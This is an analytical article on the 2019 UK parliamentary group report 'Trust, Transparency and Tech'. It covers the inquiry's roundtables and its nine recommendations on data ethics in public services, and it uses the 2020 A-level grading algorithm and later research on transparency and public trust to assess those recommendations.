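# "Trust, Transparency and Tech": the 2019 parliamentary group report on data ethics in UK public services

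## How the inquiry came about and what evidence it heard, 2017 to April 2019

*Trust, Transparency and Tech* is a report on how UK public services should use personal data and algorithms. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics and the think tank Policy Connect launched it in the House of Commons on 21 May 2019. They mainly demanded that all publicly funded service providers, including NHS trusts, police forces, universities and private contractors, meet a common set of ethics duties. They called this a "licence to operate", although no regulator would have issued a permit. The rest of the nine recommendations dealt with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a new government advisory body, and with Parliament's scrutiny of the field.

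The press pack that Policy Connect (2019) prepared for the launch contains all nine, an outline of the inquiry's method and the names of the people who came to its meetings. The account below is based on that pack and the inquiry's working papers rather than the full text of the report.

The report has two titles. The press pack uses *Trust, Transparency & Tech: building ethical data policies for the public good*. Policy Connect's *Research* lists it as *Trust, Transparency and Technology: Building Data Policies for the Public Good*, without the word "ethical", and the trade body techUK used that form too, in the note behind WiredGov's *APPG on Data Analytics launch new Trust, Transparency and Tech report* (2019). The group's follow-up report, *Our Place Our Data* (Tindale and Muirhead, 2021), dates the original report to October 2019, although the same two people wrote both, but the embargo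 notice, the launch event and techUK's note all point to May.

### An informal group and its secretariat

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal gathering of MPs and peers who share an interest. It has no official status in Parliament, which limits the weight of its publications. A select committee, which is an official body of one or both Houses, can summon witnesses and papers, and the government replies to its reports. An all-party group can only invite people to give evidence, and ministers are free to ignore its recommendations. The group on data analytics (from here on, the APPG) acknowledged its unofficial status in a notice in Policy Connect's *All-Party Parliamentary Group calls for strong deal on public ‘right to know’*, saying that neither House nor any of their committees had approved the report.

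Policy Connect, a cross-party think tank, did most of the work through its industry and technology team, and described the project as the APPG's first inquiry. It runs several APPGs, on subjects from carbon monoxide to manufacturing, as well as standing commissions on skills and higher education. Outside organisations pay it to act as a group's secretariat. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data Analytics APPG*, which reproduces that group's register entries, its secretariat support was worth £70,501 in the year from July 2018, but the entry does not name the payers.

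### The new Centre and the mood of 2018

The APPG began the inquiry after ministers used the 2017 Budget to promise a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (the Centre), because it wanted to influence what the Centre would do.

The UK government set out the Centre's advisory role in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), its response to a consultation that had drawn over 100 replies. Ministers asked the Centre to look for gaps in the rules on data and artificial intelligence (AI), agree best practice, and tell the government where it needed to act. It would have no power to regulate. It also had little formal independence. It began as an advisory committee of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the department's civil servants staffed it, and its chair had to agree each year's work programme with the Secretary of State.

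Ministers called this an interim arrangement. They said they would establish the Centre and its powers in an Act of Parliament once it had completed a first phase of work, but gave no date. In the meantime they undertook to respond to its substantive recommendations within six months and to lay its annual report before Parliament. Some respondents to the consultation had doubts about the whole design. Charities and academics wondered whether a body with close links to business could challenge unethical practice, while some firms thought the plan focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation.

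The Commons Science and Technology Committee had already covered much of the APPG's ground in *Algorithms in decision-making*, published on 23 May 2018. The committee asked the government to publish a list of the algorithms with significant impacts that central government was using, and wanted explanations of how algorithms work to be public by default where the algorithms affect people's rights and liberties. It described a "right to explanation" as a key part of accountability, and it wanted the Centre, once it became a statutory body, to report to Parliament every year. Two of the APPG's better-known proposals, the right to explanation and the annual report to Parliament, therefore had a precedent from a body with more standing. The APPG could add a closer look at particular services and the private firms that help to run them.

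Two days after the committee reported, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's new privacy law, took effect in the UK. It let people opt out of most fully automated decisions. The committee was concerned that a decision might no longer count as automated if an official simply approved an algorithm's suggestion, and that the person affected might then have no protection. People also cannot opt out of an automated process they do not know about.

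Two months earlier, in March 2018, newspapers had revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The committee wanted the Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, to review the lessons of the affair without delay. Jonathan Shaw, Policy Connect's chief executive, still cited the affair in late 2019 when he explained why the APPG's report mattered.

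### How the inquiry worked

Policy Connect and the APPG did a first round of scoping in July 2018, and a steering group settled the themes in November. The MPs Darren Jones (Labour) and Lee Rowley (Conservative) co-chaired the inquiry. They sat on the final steering group with Shaw and two Oxford professors, Luciano Floridi (a philosopher of information) and Marina Jirotka (who studies human-centred computing). The group also included one person each from Jisc, which provides digital services to UK universities and colleges; the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte; and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA).

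Policy Connect's *Technology and Data Ethics Inquiry Terms of Reference for Inquiry* argued that others had dealt well enough with how to establish trust but had neglected what happens after someone breaks it, specifically where people go for redress and who sets the standard. The organisers limited the inquiry to the next five to ten years and thought it unlikely that they would recommend new primary legislation. In the end they did call for an Act to establish the Centre, something ministers had already promised in principle.

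The APPG gathered written evidence through an open call, Policy Connect's *Technology and Data Ethics Inquiry Call for Evidence*. It asked eight questions, most of them broad, such as how government and business can promote trust. The two more specific questions were whether "social consent" could replace the consent of individuals, and how far social benefit could override personal privacy when public institutions use data. The inquiry received thirty submissions. In *ALT invites Member input to Technology and Data Ethics Inquiry*, the Association for Learning Technology asked its members for case studies that it could collate into a single response.

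The rest of the evidence came from four roundtables in Parliament, on education (27 November 2018), autonomous vehicles (4 December), health (8 January 2019) and policing (15 January). Policy Connect dated the start of the evidence-taking to December in its press pack, but the Association for Learning Technology, which had a representative at the education session, also placed that session in November. Each time, one guest gave a short introduction, the others discussed it, and the steering group then reviewed what it had heard. The attendance lists have between ten and fourteen names per session. The steering group went through the findings as a whole in April 2019, the month in which the organisers had first hoped to publish.

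### What the roundtables argued about

Mara Richard of Civitas Learning, a student-analytics company, opened the education session by describing how universities use data to track students' engagement and predict how they will do. According to Policy Connect's summary, several participants argued that students had never given informed consent to much of this collection and reuse, and that trust suffers when they find out. Someone described a case in which a university had revealed a person's disability to others. Others replied that public interest and codes of practice were sufficient justification, which is also the approach of the Higher Education Statistics Agency.

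There was less disagreement about bias. A system that flags students for intervention can draw the wrong conclusion about someone who learns differently or comes from an unusual background. Jones worried that staff would act on such flags because a computer had produced them. Rowley asked whether universities needed all this data, and whether some were using it to cut costs or replace human contact. Discussion of data breaches at universities led to redress, which was supposed to be the inquiry's speciality, but participants seem to have done no more than agree that it was important. Phil Richards of Jisc, which runs a national learning analytics service, made the most concrete suggestion. He proposed a statutory code of practice that might borrow from Jisc's own code for learning analytics.

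At the vehicles session, the privacy adviser Ivana Bartoletti began with the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether it is acceptable to cause one person's death to save several others. Policy Connect recorded the view that the public hears about it far too often. On this view, the situation is unlikely to arise, solving the problem would not resolve the real difficulties, and the drama puts people off the technology.

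On this view, the real difficulties were about data and control. Vehicles may collect more data than they need about passengers and passers-by. One participant said that companies treat the data and algorithms that make the vehicle function, unlike personal data, as sensitive intellectual property, and so do not share them freely. This distinction deserved more attention than it seems to have had. After a crash, an investigator would presumably want those records most. Others asked who designs the algorithms, since the programmed behaviour of privately owned cars could end up shaping the rules of public streets.

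On health data, according to Policy Connect, the participants agreed that people are broadly content to share data with the NHS but uneasy about companies that want to profit from the same records. The participants were especially concerned about the lack of oversight of this private access. Andrew Davies, of the Association of British HealthTech Industries, argued for a standard framework because some NHS trusts handle data better than others. He also favoured data trusts, in which several organisations pool data under shared oversight.

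The harder question was how often to ask patients for consent. Data that patients give for one purpose is often useful for another, and several participants thought that asking again each time would wear patients out. Many also thought that a system in which patients manage their own permissions would be too complicated. Some preferred implied consent, provided that the NHS makes its use of data easy to see and understand. This is close to the "social consent" in the call for evidence, and it contributed to the report's later request for a review of assumed consent. It is unclear whether patients would agree. One participant pointed out that nobody had really discussed consent with the public, and the attendance list includes medConfidential, which campaigns on medical privacy, but no patients' organisation.

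Policing was the most contentious subject, as both co-chairs said at the start. Boyd Mulvey, chief executive of the software firm Chorus, told the meeting that police had used data to find high-crime areas for over a century and that the main recent change was larger data sets. He thought police should use all available data to prevent crime and reduce reoffending. Hannah Couchman of the civil liberties group Liberty disagreed, warning that predictive systems can entrench existing discrimination, that forces are not open about how they gather and use data, and that officers may defer to a computer even when its data are poor, a tendency known as automation bias. Marion Oswald, of the Centre for Information Rights, added that many data sets cannot take account of legal safeguards such as reasonable suspicion.

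Critics and suppliers more or less agreed that central government had given police forces little guidance on new technology, and that Britain's decentralised policing made the gap worse. Alexander Babuta of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, was among those who made this complaint. But hardly anyone present could say how forces were coping. Policy Connect noted the lack of active participation by the police, and the attendance list includes no police force. The steering group said it would seek more evidence. The press pack does not list who made the 30 submissions, so it is unclear whether any force sent written evidence.

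### Other people's numbers

The press pack has a page and a half of statistics, nearly all taken from other sources. Liberty had found at least 14 UK police forces using predictive analytics, which would be just under a third of the country's territorial forces. Policy Connect credits Liberty with this figure in the pack's list of statistics, but in the press release Floridi presents it with the words "we found". The figure counts forces and does not measure whether the systems work or whom they harm, and it came from one of the two sides in the policing dispute.

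The report gives no source for a second figure, that at least 23 government bodies work directly on the development of data and technology, not counting the ethics committees that most departments have in some form. The APPG used this figure to argue that somebody needed to coordinate the bodies. The figure is plausible, but nobody can check it without the list of bodies and a definition of "work directly".

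The figures on public awareness are better documented, and come from a 2018 YouGov survey for the RSA (Royal Society of Arts). Only 32 percent of people knew that organisations use AI to make decisions in general, 14 percent knew about automated decisions in the workplace, and 9 percent knew about them in the criminal justice system. These figures are good support for telling people when a machine has made a decision about them, but weaker support for the APPG's broader case about trust, because people cannot distrust something they have not heard of. Policy Connect also cited a survey of 1,000 technology workers by the think tank Doteveryone, in which 28 percent had seen decisions about a technology that they felt could harm people or society. That finding is about the technology industry rather than public services in particular.

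The pack describes no survey by the inquiry itself. Policy Connect says "the APPG's research" found that users need to know up front when they are dealing with AI, but it gives no sample or method, and the phrase probably refers to the roundtables and submissions. When campaigners, suppliers and academics independently complain about missing guidance, there is probably a gap, and a single case of a disclosed disability is enough to prove that such disclosures happen. But this kind of evidence is much less useful for establishing how common biased student analytics are, or what patients would accept in place of repeated consent. The inquiry also did not test whether the duties it later proposed would make anyone trust a public service more.

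### Supporters and ties

Jisc and Deloitte supported the project, and each had a seat on the steering group. Richards represented Jisc, and Paul Garel-Jones, a risk advisory partner, represented Deloitte. When the inquiry opened, Policy Connect called both organisations its sponsors and named ACCA as a third backer. Three of the eight people on the steering group therefore came from organisations backing the work. The Open Data Institute was included in the original terms of reference but was no longer listed by the time of the launch.

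These seats carried some influence, because under the terms of reference the steering group set the agenda and guest list for each roundtable and decided which written evidence to use. Deloitte staff attended all four sessions. Three of the four opening speakers came from suppliers or their trade association: Civitas for education, the health technology industry for health, and Chorus for policing. The register also lists Chorus among the organisations that paid for the APPG's secretariat from February 2020, a year after Mulvey spoke, but there is no sign that it was paying at the time. None of this proves that anyone skewed the findings, and the new duties would have fallen partly on Jisc's own members. Deloitte, by contrast, sells advice on managing the risks of analytics and could expect more business if every public service provider had to show that its data use was ethical.

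The inquiry had even closer ties to the Centre. Centre staff attended the education, vehicles and policing roundtables, as might be expected since the APPG wanted to shape the Centre's work. Floridi, the inquiry's academic adviser, was also on the Centre's board. *Exeter Fellow awarded key role in shaping the UK’s digital future* (Exeter College, Oxford, 2018) records that the government announced his appointment on 20 November 2018, a week after the steering group's scoping meeting and a week before the first roundtable. He helped to oversee the whole inquiry, which ended by asking for the Centre to be given a larger programme and legal independence. Policy Connect disclosed his board seat in the press pack, in the same passage in which he called the support of a dedicated select committee "vital".

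## What the report asked of public services

The first five recommendations set out the duties in the "licence to operate". The law already covered much of this. The legal charity Public Law Project (2023) has described the UK's rules on freedom of information, data protection, equality and human rights as a "patchwork" of vital but imperfect safeguards. Most of the five recommendations can be understood as attempts to fill specific gaps in these rules.

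### Asking the public before building the system

Under recommendation 1, a provider would carry out an ethical assessment while designing a service, and would have to seek the public's views on "data exploitation" and build them in. The GDPR already required an impact assessment before any use of personal data that was likely to put people's rights at high risk. It also required organisations to ask the people affected for their views, but only "where appropriate". The APPG wanted to make this consultation routine, and to widen the questions from data protection to ethics in general.

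The recommendation does not specify who would judge the assessment or what would happen if the public disliked the plan. It also does not require organisations to publish the assessment, although the UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee had asked regulators a year earlier to encourage this. A hospital trust could probably meet the recommendation by running a survey, without changing its plans.

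### Freedom of information and private contractors

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. The authority normally has 20 working days to reply, and anyone refused can complain to the Information Commissioner. NHS trusts, police forces and universities already had to comply with the Act in 2019. Private contractors generally did not, although the Act covers information they hold on an authority's behalf. Recommendation 2 therefore mainly added that contractors, too, would have to give citizens "simple and meaningful information".

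It is less clear how citizens would have got this information. In the 2019 press pack, they would receive it "via" the transparency principles behind freedom of information, which would apply to everyone using data to deliver public services. When Tindale and Muirhead restated the recommendation in 2021, they wrote "akin to" those principles instead. The first wording could mean extending the existing system to contractors, so that a citizen might be able to take a contractor's refusal to the Information Commissioner. Under the second, contractors would have a separate duty similar to freedom of information, and its deadlines, exemptions and complaints route would still have to be decided. The change may have been accidental. Both versions refer to the principles behind the Freedom of Information Act rather than the Act itself, though the later one does at least use the word "duty".

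In a notice for a September 2019 event, Policy Connect (2019) gave a third version of the principle, describing it as giving citizens "meaningful information about themselves". That is a different right, because people request their own data under data protection law, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts that data from disclosure.

Extending the Act would not have been enough. *Data Scores as Governance*, a study of data systems in public services, used freedom of information requests to find out what local government was doing. Although the Act already covered these bodies, their answers were very uneven, and the researchers found no established guidelines on what to disclose. A contractor with trade secrets to protect would have had a stronger reason to withhold details.

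### The right to explanation

In 2019, the opt-out from automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR covered decisions based solely on automated processing that had legal or similarly significant effects on the person. It did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person could still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that the law authorised, the Data Protection Act 2018 required the organisation to tell the person in writing that the decision was automated. The person then had a month to ask the organisation to reconsider or to make a new decision that was not solely automated. Police forces had similar obligations under a separate part of the Act. These protections applied only to solely automated decisions, which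 is why the Science and Technology Committee worried about officials who simply approve what an algorithm suggests.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled people to reasons for an automated decision. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining how it reached a particular decision. The GDPR mentions a right to the second kind of explanation only in its non-binding preamble. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and her colleagues took to mean a general description of the system.

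Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is only meaningful if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. This, they argued, amounts to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely agreed with them in 2025, in an Austrian case about a credit check, but by then its rulings no longer bound British courts.

Recommendation 3 would have required every provider of UK public services to give easily understood information on the factors behind a "black-box" decision, as they affected the individual. It did not limit this duty to "solely" automated decisions, so the duty would have covered decisions that an official had signed off.

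The APPG asked only for the factors behind a decision to be disclosed, whereas the committee had wanted an explanation and as much transparency as possible. A person who learns that their postcode counted against them still does not know how much it counted, or whether a different postcode would have changed the result. The press release went further and promised a right to know that decisions "are not influenced by algorithmic bias". A list of factors in one person's case could not show that, because detecting bias usually requires comparing many cases.

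Floridi's involvement in the inquiry is consistent with his work on the 2017 paper, because he and his co-authors had proposed changes to the law as well as pointing out the gap in it. If their critics were right, recommendation 3 would have added less, at least for fully automated decisions.

### Who would answer for an algorithm

In recommendation 4, the APPG asked for clear lines of accountability to the top of every organisation and for complaints and redress procedures that are easy to use. It suggested extending the role of the Data Protection Officer and updating the responsibilities of company directors.

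Neither suggestion fits very well. The GDPR already made public authorities appoint a Data Protection Officer who reports to the highest level of management, and the ICO's *Guide to accountability and governance* (2023) tells organisations to take responsibility for compliance at that level. But the officer's job is to advise and monitor, so an officer who also had to answer for the organisation's algorithms would be checking their own work. Directors' duties would not cover most public bodies, since police forces and NHS trusts are not companies. They would cover contractors, but directors generally owe their duties to the company, so a patient or student could not easily rely on them. Redress would have been more useful to an individual, but the recommendation sets no deadline for it and names no outside body to hear an appeal.

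Only recommendation 5 names an enforcer. It proposes a review of government departments' existing arrangements, to make sure that they give local service providers, such as NHS trusts and police forces, a coherent ethics framework. The regulator for each sector would enforce the framework. Where necessary, departments would also have independent data ethics advisory boards, which could link to the Centre and to the AI Council, another new advisory body.

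In the press pack, the inquiry's co-chair, Darren Jones, said that the APPG wanted the Centre to implement "a single ethical framework for all public bodies" and their contractors, but the recommendation itself would have given departments the main role and the Centre an optional linking role. Using existing regulators would have avoided the cost of a new one, but their powers vary a lot. The Care Quality Commission can prosecute a healthcare provider, while the police inspectorate can only inspect and report, so it cannot order a chief constable to stop using particular software.

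### A test case: A-level grades in 2020

In 2020, ministers cancelled the summer exams because of COVID-19, which led to an unplanned test of these ideas. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, needed another way to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Ministers wanted a similar pattern of results to earlier years.

Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the model then predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how that year's students had done in earlier exams. Students received those grades in rank order. Suppose a college has 20 candidates in a subject and one in ten normally gets an A*. If the current group is about as strong as usual,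 the top two get an A* and the third does not, even if the teachers thought all three deserved one. Where a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, the statistics were too weak for this method, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades.

Ofqual consulted on the approach and received 12,623 responses in two weeks in April, according to its *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020). Of those who answered the question, 54 percent agreed with putting more weight on schools' past results than on teachers' grades, and 33 percent disagreed. Some respondents objected that a student who had excelled would suffer for the poor results of earlier students at the same school, which later became the central complaint. Ofqual accepted that the model could not allow for such students and pointed them to exams in the autumn. It also moved the aim of using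 a transparent, easily explained method to the end of its list, "so as to not overstate its importance", after some respondents said that fairness should come first.

Students could not appeal against their teachers' grade or ranking, though they could complain if they had evidence of bias or discrimination. Only a school could appeal to an exam board, on the grounds that someone had used the wrong data or made a procedural mistake. A student whose school refused to appeal could challenge that refusal within the school. Of the respondents, 47 percent agreed with limiting appeals to schools and 42 percent disagreed, and most of those who disagreed were students, parents and carers. Two days before the results came out, the Education Secretary promised that students could also appeal on the basis of their mock exams, but Ofqual withdrew its rules for this within hours of publishing them.

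Ofqual had published its decisions in May, and its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) warned schools that a substantial number of students would have at least one grade adjusted. However, the full technical report came out only on results day, according to Schools Week's *A-level results 2020 top grades up by 2.4 percentage points* (2020). It showed that the process had lowered 39.1 percent of the 718,276 A-level grades schools had submitted, or about 281,000, and raised about 2 percent. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but around 25,000 were by two or more.

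Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Its separate analysis, *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), reported that better-off students had lost more at grades A and A*, and poorer students more at the lower grades. Even so, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain much of this gap, because teachers' grades, which were generally optimistic, had the most weight there.

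Ofqual dropped the model after days of protest. Students received the higher of their school's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

The licence to operate would probably not have prevented this. Ofqual had more or less met the duty to seek the public's views before settling the design, and most respondents had backed its central choice. It did worse at providing simple information, because outsiders could read the principles in May but could not test the full method until it had produced the grades. Earlier publication might have helped by giving schools and statisticians time to find the problem with class sizes. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts in April, but they would not accept the confidentiality agreement.

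A right to explanation would have given students a clear account of what had happened, but not a better grade. The explanation would often have been short, for example that the teachers had ranked the student third and the college's record allowed for two A*s. The Information Commissioner's Office said in August 2020 that Ofqual did not consider the model to involve automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part in the decisions. On that view, Article 22 as worded did not apply, but recommendation 3 would have.

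Ofqual fell furthest short on redress, so recommendation 4 had a better chance of changing people's results. But a fair appeals process would have been hard to design. Ofqual pointed out that without a common exam there was no standard for judging a teacher's opinion, and that moving one student up the ranking moves another down. If students had challenged even a tenth of the lowered grades, exam boards would also have had to decide about 28,000 cases in the few weeks before university terms began.

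Recommendation 5 would have faced a different problem, because Ofqual, the regulator that would normally enforce an ethics framework for exams, had designed the model. An independent advisory board might have helped more than anything else in the licence, if it could question the ministers' instruction as well as the statistics. The teachers' grades would have put 37.7 percent of entries at A or A*, compared with 27.6 percent under the model, so any method that kept results close to those of earlier years would have lowered many grades, however openly Ofqual had explained it.

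### Principles or rules

Lord Knight of Weymouth chaired an APPG roundtable on the licence to operate in September 2019. According to Policy Connect (2019), the participants wanted to avoid a "one-size-fits-all" approach and preferred an overarching set of principles to detailed rules. Their concern is reasonable, since a parking fine and a decision about cancer treatment call for very different explanations.

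Someone with a complaint needs to know what the provider must disclose and by when. Principles are not much use for this, though the APPG could reply that it had mostly proposed principles and left the details to each sector's regulator. Roundtable participants suggested that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which gives the intelligence services sweeping powers over personal data under strict oversight, could be a benchmark for other public services. Their example also supports having detailed rules, because the Act is long and very detailed, and requires a judge to approve the most intrusive warrants.

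In research on AI governance for the Centre, the consultancy BritainThinks found that people wanted the same principles of transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy to apply everywhere, with specific limits for each context. Tindale and Muirhead moved towards the roundtable's position in 2021, when they asked for a national framework centred on "simplicity and flexibility", but they still wanted a right to explanation.

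### Whether openness produces trust

Much of the APPG's argument depended on the idea that people will trust public services more if they know how those services use data. Naomi Sharman of the Information Commissioner's Office made the same point at the September roundtable. In *Public trust and transparency* (2020), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation supported a mandatory transparency duty for public bodies but warned against assuming that more transparency would inevitably lead to more trust. It then commissioned a study of which kinds of transparency might work.

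For BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), researchers recruited 36 people, of whom 32 completed the study. They sought a varied rather than representative sample, with an even spread of high and low trust in institutions. Over four weeks in April and May 2021, participants used video discussions and an online forum to consider three uses of algorithms: scoring video interviews for a public sector job, predicting where police officers would be needed, and checking number plates in a car park.

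Participants' trust in a system depended heavily on where it was used, more than on their prior knowledge of technology or trust in it. On a scale of one to ten, they gave an average of 7.5 for parking, 4.7 for policing and 3.9 for recruitment. Learning more did not always raise trust. During the study, one man's score for the policing system rose from 4 to 7, while one woman's fell from 7 to 5. She thought a list of possible risks would only alarm people.

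Participants wanted every category of information to be available somewhere, but they did not expect to read it unless something went wrong. They eventually designed a two-tier system in which people affected by an algorithm would get a short notice about what it does, why the organisation uses it and whom to ask, and the rest would be online. BritainThinks concluded that making information available was unlikely to have much effect on trust, and that active notices would have more.

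With 32 people and no comparison group, the study cannot measure the effect of openness on trust, and BritainThinks itself advised against generalising from the figures. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour. Still, the findings raise a problem for recommendation 2, because information that people have to request will reach few of them. They fit better with recommendation 3, under which the provider would have to explain the decision to the person it affected.

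Openness may be worth having even if it does little to increase trust. Some participants expected journalists, researchers and charities to check the details for them and raise any concerns, which could work even if almost nobody else looked. People's trust in a service should then depend on what those experts find. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation made a similar point in a report on data sharing, arguing that the only sustainable way to build trust is to "operate in a trustworthy way".

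The A-level case fits this view. Ofqual explained its model at great length on results day, and people protested anyway. In a later survey by BCS, the professional body for IT, 53 percent of British adults had "no faith" in any organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them, as cited in Computer Weekly's *Transparency is essential as we enter the era of government by algorithm*. Some evidence suggests that protection matters to people as well as information. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Who cares what the public think?* (2022) reports a survey by the Centre in which people were more willing to share data if strict rules protected them. That would make enforcement and redress especially important to the licence to operate, but the APPG's recommendations were vaguest on both.

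## What it asked of the Centre and Parliament, and how it was received, 2019 to 2021

Recommendations 6 to 9 concerned the Centre and Parliament. The Centre could have set the standards for the licence to operate, and Parliament could have asked difficult questions when services ignored them. Only recommendation 6 would have required service providers to do anything new, and it assigned enforcement to a body that had no power to compel anyone.

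### A kitemark, guidance on trials and a plate for driverless cars

Under recommendation 6, the Centre would develop "a user-friendly means - such as a kitemark" to tell people when a machine had made a decision or they were dealing with a machine. It would then "mandate" the mark's use in higher-risk public services. The Centre would also write guidance on responsible trials of AI, including facial recognition, and find a way for pedestrians and other road users to recognise a self-driving vehicle. The model for this was the "P" plate, which newly qualified drivers in Britain can choose to display.

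"Kitemark" is an odd name for the label, because shoppers take the real Kitemark, which belongs to the British Standards Institution, as a sign that somebody has tested the product. The APPG's version would have shown only that a machine was involved, so a patient seeing it on a hospital letter might wrongly conclude that someone had checked the algorithm. FE News' *Full benefits of data analytics will only be realised* (2019) more accurately called it a badge.

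The label would work well enough for chatbots, but many decisions involve both a person and a computer. If a tutor phones a student because a computer has flagged them, it is not obvious whether the tutor or the computer made the decision. Providers could have left the label off such decisions by arguing, as Ofqual did about A-levels, that people took part in them. Labelling every decision that involved an algorithm would prevent this, but people might then see the label so often that they stopped noticing it.

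Guidance on trials was probably more urgent for facial recognition than for automated vehicles, since the government had published a code of practice for automated vehicle trials in February 2019. Tindale and Muirhead later described a pilot at the Trafford Centre, a Manchester shopping centre, which monitored visitors for six months with police support. The organisers paused it after allegations that it lacked sufficient legal oversight. They could have checked their plans against guidance, although they could also have ignored it.

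The plate for driverless cars seemed more urgent in 2019 than it does now, because the government expected fully self-driving cars on UK roads by 2021. The plate might help pedestrians who would otherwise try to catch the driver's eye, but it might also encourage people to step out in front of a car they expect to brake.

The Centre could have designed the label, drafted the guidance and proposed a plate without new powers, but it could not have made anyone use them. Its chair, Roger Taylor, had told MPs three months before the launch that its only power was to advise the government, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). Ministers could have told their own departments to use the label, and public bodies could have written it into contracts. Making police forces and universities use it would probably have taken a regulator or a new law.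 The APPG wanted the Centre to work with "departmental data ethics centres", but its only example, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, was a policy unit for self-driving vehicles with no authority over hospitals or schools.

The Centre was also short of money. It had £2.5 million for the year and had already committed to in-depth reviews of online targeting and algorithmic bias. Taylor warned the MPs that the Centre could easily take on too much and achieve very little.

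### Assumed consent and public consent

In recommendation 7, the APPG asked ministers to prioritise work on consent and to invite the Centre to review "a model for assumed public consent for common good". The review would compare informed and implied consent and look for a process that was more than a tick-box exercise. This was within the Centre's advisory role, provided the Secretary of State agreed to add it to the work programme.

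Assumed consent is harder to reconcile with the rest of the report. In the press release, Policy Connect called for a settlement based on "public consent, cooperation and openness", which suggests that society debates how services should use data and broadly agrees. Under assumed consent, nobody asks the individual, who is presumed to agree. The two are compatible if the debate comes first and people can opt out, but that debate had not really happened, as the health roundtable had heard. The press pack cites a 2018 Open Data Institute study which found that the NHS would need more open discussion with the public to keep their confidence in implied consent.

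There is also a legal difficulty, because consent under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, not silence. Public bodies often do not need consent under data protection law, because they can use personal data when a public task requires it. Confidentiality law does recognise implied consent in healthcare, mainly when staff share records to treat a patient, and the APPG may have had this in mind. Outside that setting, the review would have been about when services can use data without asking, and calling this "consent" makes it sound more voluntary than it is.

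The APPG wanted the review to take account of "lessons learnt" but did not say which. An obvious candidate is care.data, a plan to collect patients' GP records centrally unless they opted out. The government abandoned it in 2016 after years of objections.

A participant in the APPG's later inquiry showed how hard it is to guess what people would agree to. The participant suggested that people asked whether firefighters should know where the most vulnerable households are would be surprised that they didn't already, but would be suspicious if asked whether firefighters should see medical data, even though both questions could describe the same database. Trust also varies between institutions. Tindale and Muirhead cite one survey in which 65 percent of people were comfortable with the NHS and other healthcare providers sharing their data, and another in which only 30 percent trusted central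 government to use personal information ethically. The questions were different, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it counts against a single model of assumed consent for all public services.

### What a statutory Centre would have changed

Recommendation 8 assumed that Parliament would pass an Act making the Centre an independent statutory body. The UK government had said in 2018 that it would seek this "as soon as possible", and Taylor hoped for progress in early 2020. Darren Jones had already tried to include the Centre in the Data Protection Bill, but told Taylor at the committee hearing that he had "failed miserably".

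Taylor was relaxed about the delay. He told the MPs that an independent adviser should in principle have a statutory footing, but that it would not make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice because his board would act independently anyway. That may have been true of his board, but without a statutory footing, a minister who disliked the Centre's advice could close it without asking Parliament.

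The Centre's more immediate weakness was that it could not demand information. Jones asked what powers Taylor would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. Taylor said he could only state publicly that it had refused. Jones then described a case he had heard about at the policing roundtable, in which academics reviewed a police force's predictive software. The suppliers considered their algorithms commercially sensitive, so the reviewers received a document with essentially everything blacked out, and the force felt it had ticked the box for an ethics review.

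Taylor agreed that a power to request information would be the natural first addition to the Centre's powers, perhaps followed by a duty on regulators to respond to its recommendations, but he wanted to test the voluntary approach before adding either. Jones said his inquiry would probably advise on the Centre's powers, but none of the nine recommendations includes a power to obtain information. The Act that the APPG described would have made the Centre harder to abolish, but other bodies could have ignored it as easily as before.

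Recommendation 8 mainly added a duty on the Centre to submit its "proposed annual report" to Parliament for scrutiny by select committees. Ministers had already promised to lay an annual report before Parliament, and committees could question the Centre whenever they liked, as the hearing with Taylor shows. The duty would have made this scrutiny routine. "Proposed" might mean that MPs would see a draft while they could still influence it, which would have been a bigger change, but the APPG did not explain the term.

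Legal independence from ministers would not have dealt with every conflict of interest. When the A-level model failed in 2020, Taylor chaired both the Centre, which advised the government on algorithms, and Ofqual, the regulator that had designed the model.

### A select committee for data

In recommendation 9, the APPG asked Parliament to take a greater lead on privacy and to "consider the need for" an overarching select committee. The press release called more firmly for a "tough" committee like the Public Accounts Committee or the Environmental Audit Committee, though this could be part of an existing committee's remit. Before the December 2019 election, Shaw asked for a "new, cross-cutting, dedicated Select Committee for Data". Policy Connect had made its request stronger in six months, apparently without any new evidence.

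The House of Commons can create a committee by changing its own rules, so the data committee was one of the easier proposals to carry out. Making its scrutiny rigorous would have been harder. The Public Accounts Committee relies on the National Audit Office, whose auditors have a legal right to see documents and do much of the investigation before MPs ask any questions. A data committee would have needed similar support, which the Centre could have provided if it had been able to demand information. This makes the gap in recommendation 8 more serious.

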